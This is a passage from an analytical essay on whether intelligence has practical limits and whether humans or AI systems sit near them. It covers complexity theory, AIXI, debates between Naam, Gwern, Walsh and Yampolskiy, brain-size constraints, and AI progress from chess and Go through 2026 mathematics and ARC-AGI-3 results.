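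Nobody has proved that these problems need exponential time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time proportional to some fixed power of their size, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would rule out a fast general method for the hardest NP problems, but there is no accepted proof. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one standard NP problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. If one of them is correct, the limit is looser than most people thought, though the problem might still take a very large amount of computation.

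Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, some problems will always have only approximate solutions. Those solutions can still be improved by finding better methods, which takes intelligence, so it doesn't follow that improvements will have to come from more hardware instead, as he also argues. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many for even Lloyd's computer to examine them all, but programs now beat the best humans because they pick out promising moves better than people do. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently, since brute force fails in almost every realistic domain.

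Other problems, like tic-tac-toe, leave no room for improvement. Yampolskiy's example is draughts (checkers), which programmers have completely solved.

### AIXI as an upper bound

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, shows what perfect reasoning would and would not achieve. A simplified version of its predictor guesses the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s produced by an unknown program. It starts by giving every possible program a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so the weights total at most 1. At each step it picks the digit predicted by the programs with the greater total weight, then discards every program that got the digit wrong.

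Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after M mistakes at most 2^(−M) is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight, 2^(−K) for a program of K bits, always remains. M therefore cannot exceed K. If the rule behind the string takes 1,000 bits to write down, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the string goes on for ever. But more computation cannot prevent those first mistakes, because the predictor needs data to tell the candidate programs apart.

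AIXI adds planning to this kind of prediction. No computer can run it, partly because some candidate programs never produce their next digit, and Turing's result implies that no method can identify all of these programs. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing resources to keep improving steadily.

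AIXI is hard to treat as an objective ceiling because it relies on program length, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, where changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but it can matter enormously for an agent that acts. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in some languages AIXI starts out almost certain that it will lose all future reward if it departs from one fixed routine. It therefore never departs, and never gets the evidence that would correct this belief. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, concludes that no claim about the intelligence of software can be objective unless it also covers whatever interprets the software. He proposes a different upper bound, which an agent reaches by choosing the least specific policy that fits everything it has learned. He expects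 this bound to make advanced AI more limited than AIXI suggests, and notes that extra intelligence probably wouldn't make a person a better driver. Neither AIXI nor his bound comes with an estimate of how close humans are to the limit.

### Naam's argument from N²

The novelist Ramez Naam argued by analogy with computational chemistry that AI could not rapidly redesign itself into something godlike. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take computing time that grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam supposed that the work of designing a mind of intelligence N might likewise grow as N².

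In the original version, a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team has a capacity of 1, the AI has a capacity of 2 and can design a mind of intelligence N, where N² = 2. N is then about 1.41, so the new mind is more intelligent than the team but only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. But the AI could simply copy itself and get 100%. The rule also contradicts the scenario, because a team with a capacity of 1 could only have designed a mind with N = 1 and would never have built the AI.

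*The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of Naam's post, changes the figures. The AI now designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19%, and the gains eventually add up to a doubling. Each generation multiplies intelligence by the square root of the previous factor, so the total is 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 2. This version is consistent, but an AI that began at twice the intelligence of its builders would end at four times. Since Naam says that building AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of minds, his model is an argument against a sudden explosion, but it still levels off far above any individual human.

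Nor does an N² cost have to produce a ceiling. Suppose that reaching level N takes N² units of work in total, that work accumulates from one year to the next, and that a system at level N does N units a year. Each further unit of intelligence then costs about 2N units of work, so intelligence rises by half a unit a year indefinitely. The same assumptions with other costs give these times, starting from level 1:

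| Total cost of reaching level N | Years to level 2 | Years to level 10 | Years to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| N² | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| N³ | 4.5 | 149 | 15,000 |
| 2^N | 1.3 | 125 | 10²⁸ |

Intelligence keeps doubling at regular intervals only if the work needed to reach level N is proportional to N. If the work grows as N², each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes the same division, in which doublings speed up if returns to software research are high enough and progress fizzles if they are too low. Naam is right that modest changes in difficulty separate these outcomes. Exponential growth in the work would set a practical ceiling, because the wait could reach 10²⁸ years.

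But nobody has measured how hard it is to design a mind, and molecules are a poor guide because chemists can count atoms, while intelligence has no agreed unit. Relabelling Naam's level N as level N² would make the difficulty proportional to intelligence.

The table also assumes that all resources other than the system's own intelligence stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the work going into AI design grew at that rate, N would roughly triple each year under the N² rule but rise by only about three levels a year under the 2^N rule.

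Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, agrees with Naam that there would be no sudden takeoff, also because testing improvements would take so long. An AI that tested 1,000 ideas for improving itself one after another, at 12 hours each, would need 1.4 years for a single round. He still expects a great change from growth in computing power. If that power kept doubling every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 a decade later and one a decade after that. People could then run thousands of copies, or run one copy thousands of times faster, even if the AI were no better at designing minds.

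### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern restates Naam's argument as a series of steps and disputes nearly all of them. In this version, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, and hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent solves slightly larger ones than its rivals, earns slightly more, and changes little in the long run.

He first disputes the assumption that agents need exact answers to the worst cases. Programmers have found the shortest tour for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one, as when a warehouse robot that sees poorly follows markings on the floor. Similarly, the program AlphaFold 2 avoided simulating the physics of protein folding, one of Naam's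 examples of a stubborn problem, by learning to predict the shapes of proteins from known examples.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, which are differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Two agents can face the same exponential growth while one runs a million times faster. An agent can also acquire more computers, as people have done. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

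Small advantages can have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak Elo rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, which was rated 3358. Komodo's expected score in one game is 94%, but if no game is drawn, it wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that cut its costs by 1% or 2% could gain a major advantage, because profit margins in shipping are only a few per cent.

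This is a good reply to the claim that complexity makes powerful AI impossible, but it is weaker evidence that AI would be powerful. The 1.9-million-city tour shows how well approximation works, though no future intelligence could shorten that tour by even 0.05%. A million-fold speed advantage is decisive on some tasks, and on others it raises the largest solvable problem size by only 20. Small advantages add up when a contest is repeated under fixed rules and luck averages out, as in chess, but this may not happen in a single confrontation. Gwern claims that any one of his objections would destroy the argument from complexity. Each does show that the argument is not a proof, yet several of its steps could still hold for a particular task, and machines would then have little advantage on it.

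Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, and that anyone arguing for a tighter limit on an AI's power has to work out how extra computation improves ability at particular tasks, and how that ability produces economic or military results. The physical limits leave the same questions open. They do mean that intelligence has a ceiling, and they are not close to the human level, but 10³⁵ times the brain's computation need not mean anything like 10³⁵ times its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that their list of limits doesn't readily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

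## Whether the human brain is near the limit

Physics allows for minds far more intelligent than ours, but evolution may already have found nearly the best that a thinking system can do in practice. Our being the most intelligent species on Earth doesn't settle this, because it only compares us with other animals. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests also judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to what is physically possible. The usual reason for thinking we would rank low on that scale is that natural selection built the brain out of living cells, in a body that had to find food and give birth, whereas machines have none of these restrictions.

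### The argument from evolution

According to Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, our ancestors' brains began growing about 2.5 million years ago, when they were about the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain size has tripled since. The oldest fossils of our own species are about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. MIRI infers from how young our species is that evolution has barely begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence.

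Bostrom went further in *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, calling us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If intelligence rises slowly over evolutionary time, and a species can build a civilization once it passes some threshold, then the first species to pass it will start building long before evolution can make it much more intelligent. The founders of a civilization should therefore be only just intelligent enough to found one.

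Bostrom's argument puts us near the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilization, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, and the ceiling could be only slightly higher. Our species lived for more than 280,000 years without farming. People may have been intelligent enough to farm all along but lacked a stable climate or enough accumulated knowledge, in which case we could be some way above Bostrom's minimum.

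A better argument is that evolution does not maximize intelligence. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness*, a 2025 review of research on animals, points out that extra mental ability takes space and energy, that one ability may conflict with another, and that learning quickly does not always help an animal. Brains should therefore stop evolving to be larger once a larger brain would no longer lead to more surviving offspring. That size depends on conditions such as the food supply, so the brain that evolves can be far less intelligent than biology allows.

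The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. For an adult who burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, that comes to about 400. Doubling the amount of brain tissue might require another 400 a day. A forager could starve in a bad season if they needed that much more food, but most people today could easily get it.

### Whether the birth canal held us back

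MIRI's example of a biological cost is the birth canal, which can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. Anthropologists call this conflict the obstetrical dilemma, and recent research complicates it. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, used three-dimensional measurements to fit model newborn heads into the pelvises of many primate species. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but the fit is tighter in bushbabies and squirrel monkeys, and a newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the opening it must pass through.

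Walking may not be what keeps the birth canal narrow, either. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that the parts of the pelvis that matter for childbirth are remarkably similar in Neanderthal and human females, while those that matter for walking differ. It suggests that the main conflict in recent evolution was between childbirth and the stability of the pelvic floor, the layer of muscle that supports the organs above it. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) argues that the dilemma exists. Lia Betti is also an author of the 2026 primate study, so the dispute is partly about what the dilemma consists of.

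Why the birth canal is narrow hardly matters to MIRI's argument, because neither walking upright nor the pelvic floor limits the size of a computer. It would matter if the canal had never limited the size of the adult brain, and Hofman thinks it is unlikely to be what limits growth. Much of the human brain's growth happens after birth, and he argues that adult brains could become larger without a radical change in how babies develop. He also cites calculations that heat and energy supply alone would not stop the brain's growth until it reached at least ten times its present size. If he is right, the birth canal is a poor example for MIRI to use, and the brain's wiring is what limits it.

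### Neurons and transistors

MIRI also argues that computers have much better components than brains. The table compares the brain with Nvidia's H100 chip and the optical fibre that links data centres.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 to 20 watts | 700 watts per chip |
| Basic units | 86 billion neurons | 80 billion transistors |
| Typical rate | 1.5 to 4 firings a second | about 2 billion clock cycles a second |
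| Fastest signals | about 100 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second |
| Time to cross | 1 to 5 milliseconds (cortex) | a few nanoseconds (chip) |

The firing rates are averages from *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, which draws partly on rodent experiments and gives a full range of 0.15 to 16 firings a second. Hofman reports an estimate that the cortex's wiring could support an average of about 7 firings a second. Individual neurons can fire much faster in short bursts, and the fastest reach nearly 1,000 a second.

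MIRI's claim that transistors can switch "at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire" is true. A single modern transistor can switch in about ten picoseconds, or 100 billion times a second, which is 100 million times as fast as the fastest neurons, which fire about 1,000 times a second. This is the fairest comparison, because the claim is about what each component can do. Using a chip's clock rate of 2 billion cycles a second instead gives a ratio of 500 million for a neuron firing 4 times a second, ten million for one firing 200 times, and only two million for one firing 1,000 times. But clock rate understates how fast a single transistor can switch, since each cycle has to leave time for a signal to pass through many transistors in a row.

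The ten-million-fold speed advantage of transistors over neurons is a weak guide to how much faster a computer can think. A transistor only turns a current on or off, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and the brain has billions of neurons working at once. A chatbot that writes 75 words a second is 30 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute. That is a large advantage, but far less than ten-million-fold, because the hardware does billions of operations for each word.

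Raw speed matters most for work that has to be done one step after another. People can recognise a face in half a second. In that time, a chain of neurons each firing 200 times a second can complete about 100 steps, while a chip completes a billion clock cycles. The brain therefore has to use methods that do many things at once in few steps, and some problems can't be solved that way.

The brain also can't put much extra power into a hard problem. *The restless brain* reports that changes in mental activity often add less than 5% to the brain's energy use. An AI company can use a thousand times as much computing power on a hard question as on an easy one.

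### Faster thinkers and better thinkers

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Some would give us more human-level thinkers, or faster ones, and others could improve the quality of their thinking.

| Advantage | More or faster thinking | Better thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reads several books in seconds | Only if it can make good use of what it reads |
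| Processing speed | Reaches the same ideas sooner | Can compare more options before a deadline |
| Memory | Less time spent looking things up | Can consider a large problem all at once |
| Moving between computers | Can switch to faster machines | Little direct effect |
| Exact copying | Many workers, with backups | None for any single copy |
| Sharing experience | Can pass on new skills quickly | Each copy can learn from many lifetimes |

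Copying an AI model is the clearest example of adding more thinking without making it better. Genewein and colleagues say that running more instances would not make an individual model more intelligent, though a large organisation of them might be much more intelligent collectively. If one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. More attempts don't help if each has no chance of success. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody has to pick out the right answer.

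A larger working memory is more likely to improve the thinking itself. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so an engineer who changes one part of a large program can easily forget how the change affects another. Notes help, but the engineer has to know which one to read. A machine that could process the whole program at once might find connections that no person would think to check.

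Genewein and colleagues mention a less obvious limit on sharing experience, which is that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to act. For example, suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong. Those patients do well, but the doctor's records may not show a system studying them whether the drug helped or the patients would have recovered anyway. A million copies of the system sharing those records would have the same problem, and one of them would have to run a trial.

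The report also cites Neil Lawrence's argument that high-bandwidth communication could be a disadvantage. People communicate much more slowly than they think, so they have to compress what they know into abstractions and build detailed models of each other. A machine that can send everything may never need to do either. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but they don't know whether that is enough.

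Two computer scientists, Toby Walsh and Roman Yampolskiy, disagree about whether speed alone improves thought. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) borrows the novelist Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of lessons, and that some people who are missing most of their brains have nearly normal abilities. He also notes that IQ tests are usually timed, so a faster thinker would score higher.

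Walsh is right about the dog, as far as anyone can tell, because a faster dog would still lack the brain structures for language. But the dog is a poor model for a machine that starts at human level. A good mathematician running 52,000 times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a week, and could reach results that no living mathematician will have time to reach. The advantage would be smaller in biology, because cells would not grow any faster.

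Programmers can edit software far more quickly than anyone can change DNA, an advantage that Yampolskiy lists but the table omits. Editing the software is the most direct route to better thinking, but it works only if a person or the system itself can tell which edits are improvements.

### Why a bigger brain might not help much

Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, the highest number recorded in any mammal, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. Elephants and whales have larger brains but fewer cortical neurons. Hofman argues that the wiring needed to connect more neurons would soon limit how much intelligence an animal could gain from them.

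If each of U units in a brain had its own fibre to every other unit, the brain would need U(U − 1) fibres. That is 90 fibres for 10 units and 9,900 for 100. Real brains save space by connecting each unit to only some of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to get from one module to another in about two steps.

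Wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. White matter, the long-distance fibres, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of ours. Hofman's formula predicts about half for a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the size of ours. Signals also take longer to travel along longer fibres. Thicker fibres carry them faster but take up more space, which pushes the neurons further apart. Making everything smaller doesn't solve the problem, because very thin fibres start to fire at random.

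Hofman calculates that the brain's processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present size, and that our brain has about two-thirds of that peak capacity. He also cites a 1995 model by Peter Cochrane and two colleagues, in which the best size is about twice ours and our brain is 20% to 30% below the optimum. On these figures, the best possible brain of our general type would process only 1.25 to 1.5 times as much information as ours.

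Both figures depend heavily on their assumptions. No living primate has a larger brain than ours, so Hofman has to extend his curves beyond the data. He locates the peak by calculating how much room the cortex leaves for the rest of the brain, and processing capacity may not follow that volume closely. He also assumes that the brain's basic design stays the same, though he grants that new structures could evolve. Processing capacity is also not the same as intelligence. People whose brains are the same size can differ enormously in mathematical ability, so there must be ways to improve a mind without enlarging the brain.

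Hofman's limit is still the best evidence that humans are close to a ceiling, but that ceiling applies to primate brains. Computer chips have wiring problems too, and often use more time and energy moving data than doing arithmetic. But their signals are faster, so machines can be far larger before delays become a problem. Evolution also has to modify a working brain, while an engineer can redesign the whole layout or put the memory and processors in separate buildings.

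### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives a more general reason to doubt that any mind could be far better than ours at everything. His argument, first published in 2017, starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. Under these theorems, an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. Suppose a program sees the digits 0101 and has to guess the next one. If every possible string is equally likely, the next digit is 0 half the time, so a program that looks for patterns does no better than one that always guesses 0.

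Real problems are not like this, because the world has patterns. Hoel accepts that the theorems cover every possible problem regardless of how likely each one is, so he doesn't base his argument on them and instead proposes a looser principle by analogy with evolution. We can imagine an organism that survives heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than other bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas, but no organism could do all three. He thinks a superintelligence is similarly easy to define but impossible to build. Like Kelly, he expects specialists to beat a generalist, because adapting a brain to one set of problems makes it worse at others.

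Research on people gives Hoel some support. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* describes evidence that improving one mental ability can impair another, with trade-offs between long-term and working memory, and between the stability and flexibility of memories. But psychologists have also found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If every gain came with an equal loss elsewhere, we would expect the opposite. Humans also outdo lizards at many kinds of mental tasks, and whatever we gave up in return hasn't cancelled that advantage. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a design is already as good as it can be, and Hoel doesn't show that human brains have reached that point.

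He has since acknowledged that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

How far his principle applies to machines depends on where each trade-off comes from. *Beyond Comorbidity*, a 2026 paper on evolution and mental health, describes several sources. One is a fixed budget, as when a plant can produce either many small seeds or a few large ones. A brain is limited by the food its owner can find, but a company can buy more chips. Another source is shared biochemistry, where several bodily functions rely on the same pathway. Software has no biochemistry, although training a neural network on a new skill can damage an old one.

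Direct conflicts between functions carry over more fully to machines. A memory that changes easily learns quickly but also forgets quickly, in a person or a machine, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as a weakness of today's models. Unlike a person, though, a machine can save a copy of itself before it learns something new and go back to that copy whenever it needs the old skill.

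The brain may be closer to a limit in learning from a few examples, and faster transistors are not evidence that a machine can learn more than a person from the same few experiments. By the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of training text with three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 20,000 times as much. Some of the child's advantage may come from having a brain already shaped by evolution.

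### Who has to prove what

In 2016 Walsh predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he argued against the idea that it would then improve itself at a runaway pace. One of his arguments is that intelligence may have limits of its own. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think either that we are close to such a limit or that it must be far above us.

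Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away for anyone to reach in practice, in which case they would have no visible effect on AI's progress. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change, which adds little to his argument. Walsh says that we lack evidence about where the limit is, so he and Yampolskiy could both be right. MIRI needs a reason to think that the limit is probably not near human intelligence, and neither man gives one.

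Dunbar's number is an odd choice for Walsh because it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates. By that correlation, a species with a larger brain would have larger groups, so the number describes a limit of the human brain and the correlation isn't evidence of a limit on minds in general.

There is also a reason to reject Walsh's even-handedness. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling for machines is somewhere between one and 1,000 times the human level, and equally likely to fall within each doubling. That range contains about ten doublings, so the chance that the ceiling is less than twice the human level is about 10%. The number depends on the assumed range and scale, but if nothing connects the ceiling to the human level, it would be a coincidence for the two to be close.

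If larger brains helped our ancestors, evolution would have pushed those brains towards the limit of their design, so it would not be surprising if human brains were near the limit for biological ones. Anyone who expects machines to stop near the human level too needs to explain what would stop them there, and why a different method of building them wouldn't remove that limit. The most plausible explanation is training data. Today's models learn largely from what people have written, and a system that only imitated people might never do much better than the best of them.

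The burden of proof therefore falls first on people who say that machines will level off near the human level, and even more on anyone who would rely on this for safety. MIRI also has to support premise 4, because its points about neurons and the birth canal make it likely that machines can surpass us but don't indicate by how much.

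## Whether AI systems stop at human level: the record so far

If something held machines near the human level, AI progress should slow as systems reach it. Vernor Vinge expected the opposite. Asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, he replied, "Yes, but only briefly", which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote at the start of their chapter on the intelligence explosion. MIRI's *The Problem* similarly claims that AI has so far vastly outstripped people at a task as soon as it could do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards".

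### Chess and Go

The two most famous contests between people and programs give very different answers.

| Milestone | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Plays amateurs | 1967: Mac Hack VI enters tournaments, at an Elo rating of roughly 1,450 | 1968: Albert Zobrist's program beats a novice |
| Nears professional level | 1983: Belle earns the US title of master | 2013: Crazy Stone beats a professional with a four-stone head start |
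| Beats a professional on equal terms | 1988: Deep Thought beats the grandmaster Bent Larsen | October 2015: AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 |
| Beats one of the world's best | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| Is clearly out of reach | 2006: Deep Fritz beats Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 | January 2017: AlphaGo completes a 60–0 run online |

Chess programs took 30 years to get from club player to world champion. By the dates in the table, they were in the professional range for 18 years, from the first tournament win over a grandmaster to the last important match against a champion. AlphaGo went through that range in 15 months. MIRI says that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. That is true of matches, although Lee Sedol won one game.

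How long a program stays within the range of professional skill depends on how wide that range is and how fast the program improves. Between 1967 and 1997 the best chess programs gained about 1,350 Elo points, or 45 a year. About 350 points separate an ordinary grandmaster from the best player in history, so a program improving at that rate would take about eight years to cross the gap. DeepMind rated the version of its Go program AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,144 and the version that won 60 games in a row at 4,858, a gain of about 1,700 points in 15 months. That is about 30 times the rate at which the chess programs improved.

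Neither game shows a ceiling at human level. Chess programs kept improving after 1997 by about 30 points a year, judging by Komodo's 2016 rating of 3,358. The comparison is rough, because modern programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other. Chess programs had also improved slowly before they reached grandmaster level, so slow progress through the human range is not evidence of a barrier at the top of it.

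MIRI's other example, protein structure prediction, is a poor test of whether AI spends time at human level, because people had little ability to do it unaided. Biochemists could not work out a protein's shape in their heads from its list of amino acids, so they used laboratory experiments and software.

### The argument over *The Problem*

MIRI posted *The Problem* to the forum LessWrong on 5 August 2025, and a commenter, Ryan, soon asked it to cite evidence for its claim about AI outstripping people. He thought the claim was false so far for chess, Go, mathematics, essays, code, recognising a dog in a picture and buying things online. He said MIRI could make it mostly true of Go by defining the task as beating one of the top 1,000 professionals, but he called that cherry-picking and added that Go was unusual anyway.

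A defender of the essay granted that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and gave dates that supported Ryan. Chess programs were comparable to human players from the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far better. Go programs made the same progress in about eight years, starting in 2009. Programs could recognise dogs to some extent in 2012 and were far better at it than people by about 2017. AI had arguably been able to produce essays and code since about 2020, and its output was still comparable with human work.

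The defender then tried to save the claim by raising the standard for doing a task "at all". Suppose a job needs an error rate below 10%, and a skilled person makes errors 5% of the time. The image program of 2012 made too many errors to do the job, but the programs of 2014 or 2015 could do it faster and more cheaply than people, without getting tired. This fairly describes how employers experience automation, but it replaces a claim about skill with one about cost. A program that makes as many mistakes as a person and works a thousand times faster does not show that better judgement than ours is possible.

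The defender suggested a milder claim, that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years. Ryan found that reasonable and agreed that people neglect how much room there is above human ability, so they disagreed only about how quickly AI surpasses people. Buck, another commenter, replied that the milder claim would substantially complicate the argument for an AI takeover, because superintelligence would then arrive in a world that had already had human-level AI for several years.

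The milder claim fits Go and image recognition well, but chess programs competed with professionals for much longer than a handful of years. All of these tasks are narrow, and people looking for examples of AI beating humans naturally pick tasks where it has happened.

### Why human data might be a ceiling

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, and it does best when its probabilities match what people write, including their mistakes. If 40% of club players blunder in some chess position, a perfect imitator of club players will blunder there 40% of the time too.

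Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that prediction can demand more than human ability. A scientist reads an experiment's result off an instrument and writes it down, but a model has to predict that result from the words before it. Doing this perfectly would take more knowledge than the scientist had, so the training task has no ceiling at human level. However, a model that is able to work out the right answer can still write the wrong one if that is what a person would probably have written.

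Averaging is one way to overcome this. Programmers can set a model's "temperature", T, which controls how strongly it favours likely choices. The model raises each choice's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the chess example, a temperature of 1 leaves the chance of the right move at 60%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 98%. At the lower temperature, the model nearly always plays the move that most club players would play, so their random errors cancel out. But this also reinforces the errors they share. If 60% of them fall for a trap, the model falls for it 98% of the time.

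In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can outplay the people whose games it was trained on. They trained three models on records of online chess games, with the players' ratings capped at 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At a low temperature, the first two models played at about 1,500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not clearly surpass the players in its data. The researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in that data, since better players make fewer random errors for averaging to remove.

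The experiment showed that an imitator can be better than the people it imitates, but not that it can go far beyond them, because a 1,500-rated player is still an amateur. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources. It can learn to rely on each source where that source is strongest, such as doctors for medicine and lawyers for law. It can also combine facts that no single source had put together. A model that did both would know more than any one person, though it might still struggle to find anything that was not implicit in its sources.

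### Learning without human examples

DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo on millions of positions from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games and started from the rules and random play. Its single neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability p for every possible move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

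Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, with the network suggesting which to try and how good the resulting positions are. This search gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program picks its move from π and plays on against itself until one side wins. It then adjusts the network to reduce

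(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's internal numbers small.) The first part pushes the forecast towards what happened. The second pushes the network's first guess towards the moves it chose after thinking. A better first guess makes the next search better, which gives the network something better still to copy.

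In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat the version with the 60–0 record by 89 games to 11. Human examples had been holding the earlier programs back. When DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games, it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to AlphaGo Zero after the latter's first day of training.

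DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which was not specific to Go. According to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, AlphaZero started with only the rules and became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in less than 24 hours of practice at each.

These results are the best evidence that human knowledge sets no ceiling for a machine, but they depend on features that few real problems have. The rules of Go are completely known, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. A computer can also practice much faster than a person, who would need almost 1,700 years to play 4.9 million games at eight one-hour games a day. To learn surgery or diplomacy the same way, an AI would need a simulator of patients or governments that nobody knows how to build.

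Mathematics and programming are in between. There is no opponent to play, but a computer can often check an answer. Developers therefore have a model attempt a problem many times, check each attempt, and adjust the model to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its model R1-Zero this way, without human examples of how to reason. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Using its most common answer to each problem out of 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

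This method doesn't train a model to copy human mistakes. But the model must sometimes succeed, because it learns from its successes. Developers can start with easy problems and move to harder ones, though nobody has shown how hard a problem models can learn to solve this way.

### General systems in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors across the wider FrontierMath collection and published a corrected set of 43 problems as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).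 The old and new scores are for different sets of problems, but the corrections affected 42% of the problems in the collection and could explain only part of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to quick learning. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.50% at the test's release in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

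The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% is better evidence of what people can get out of Astra with a good setup. The gap matters in looking for a ceiling because a test with only the standard harness would have made Astra look much further from human performance than it is when set up well. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

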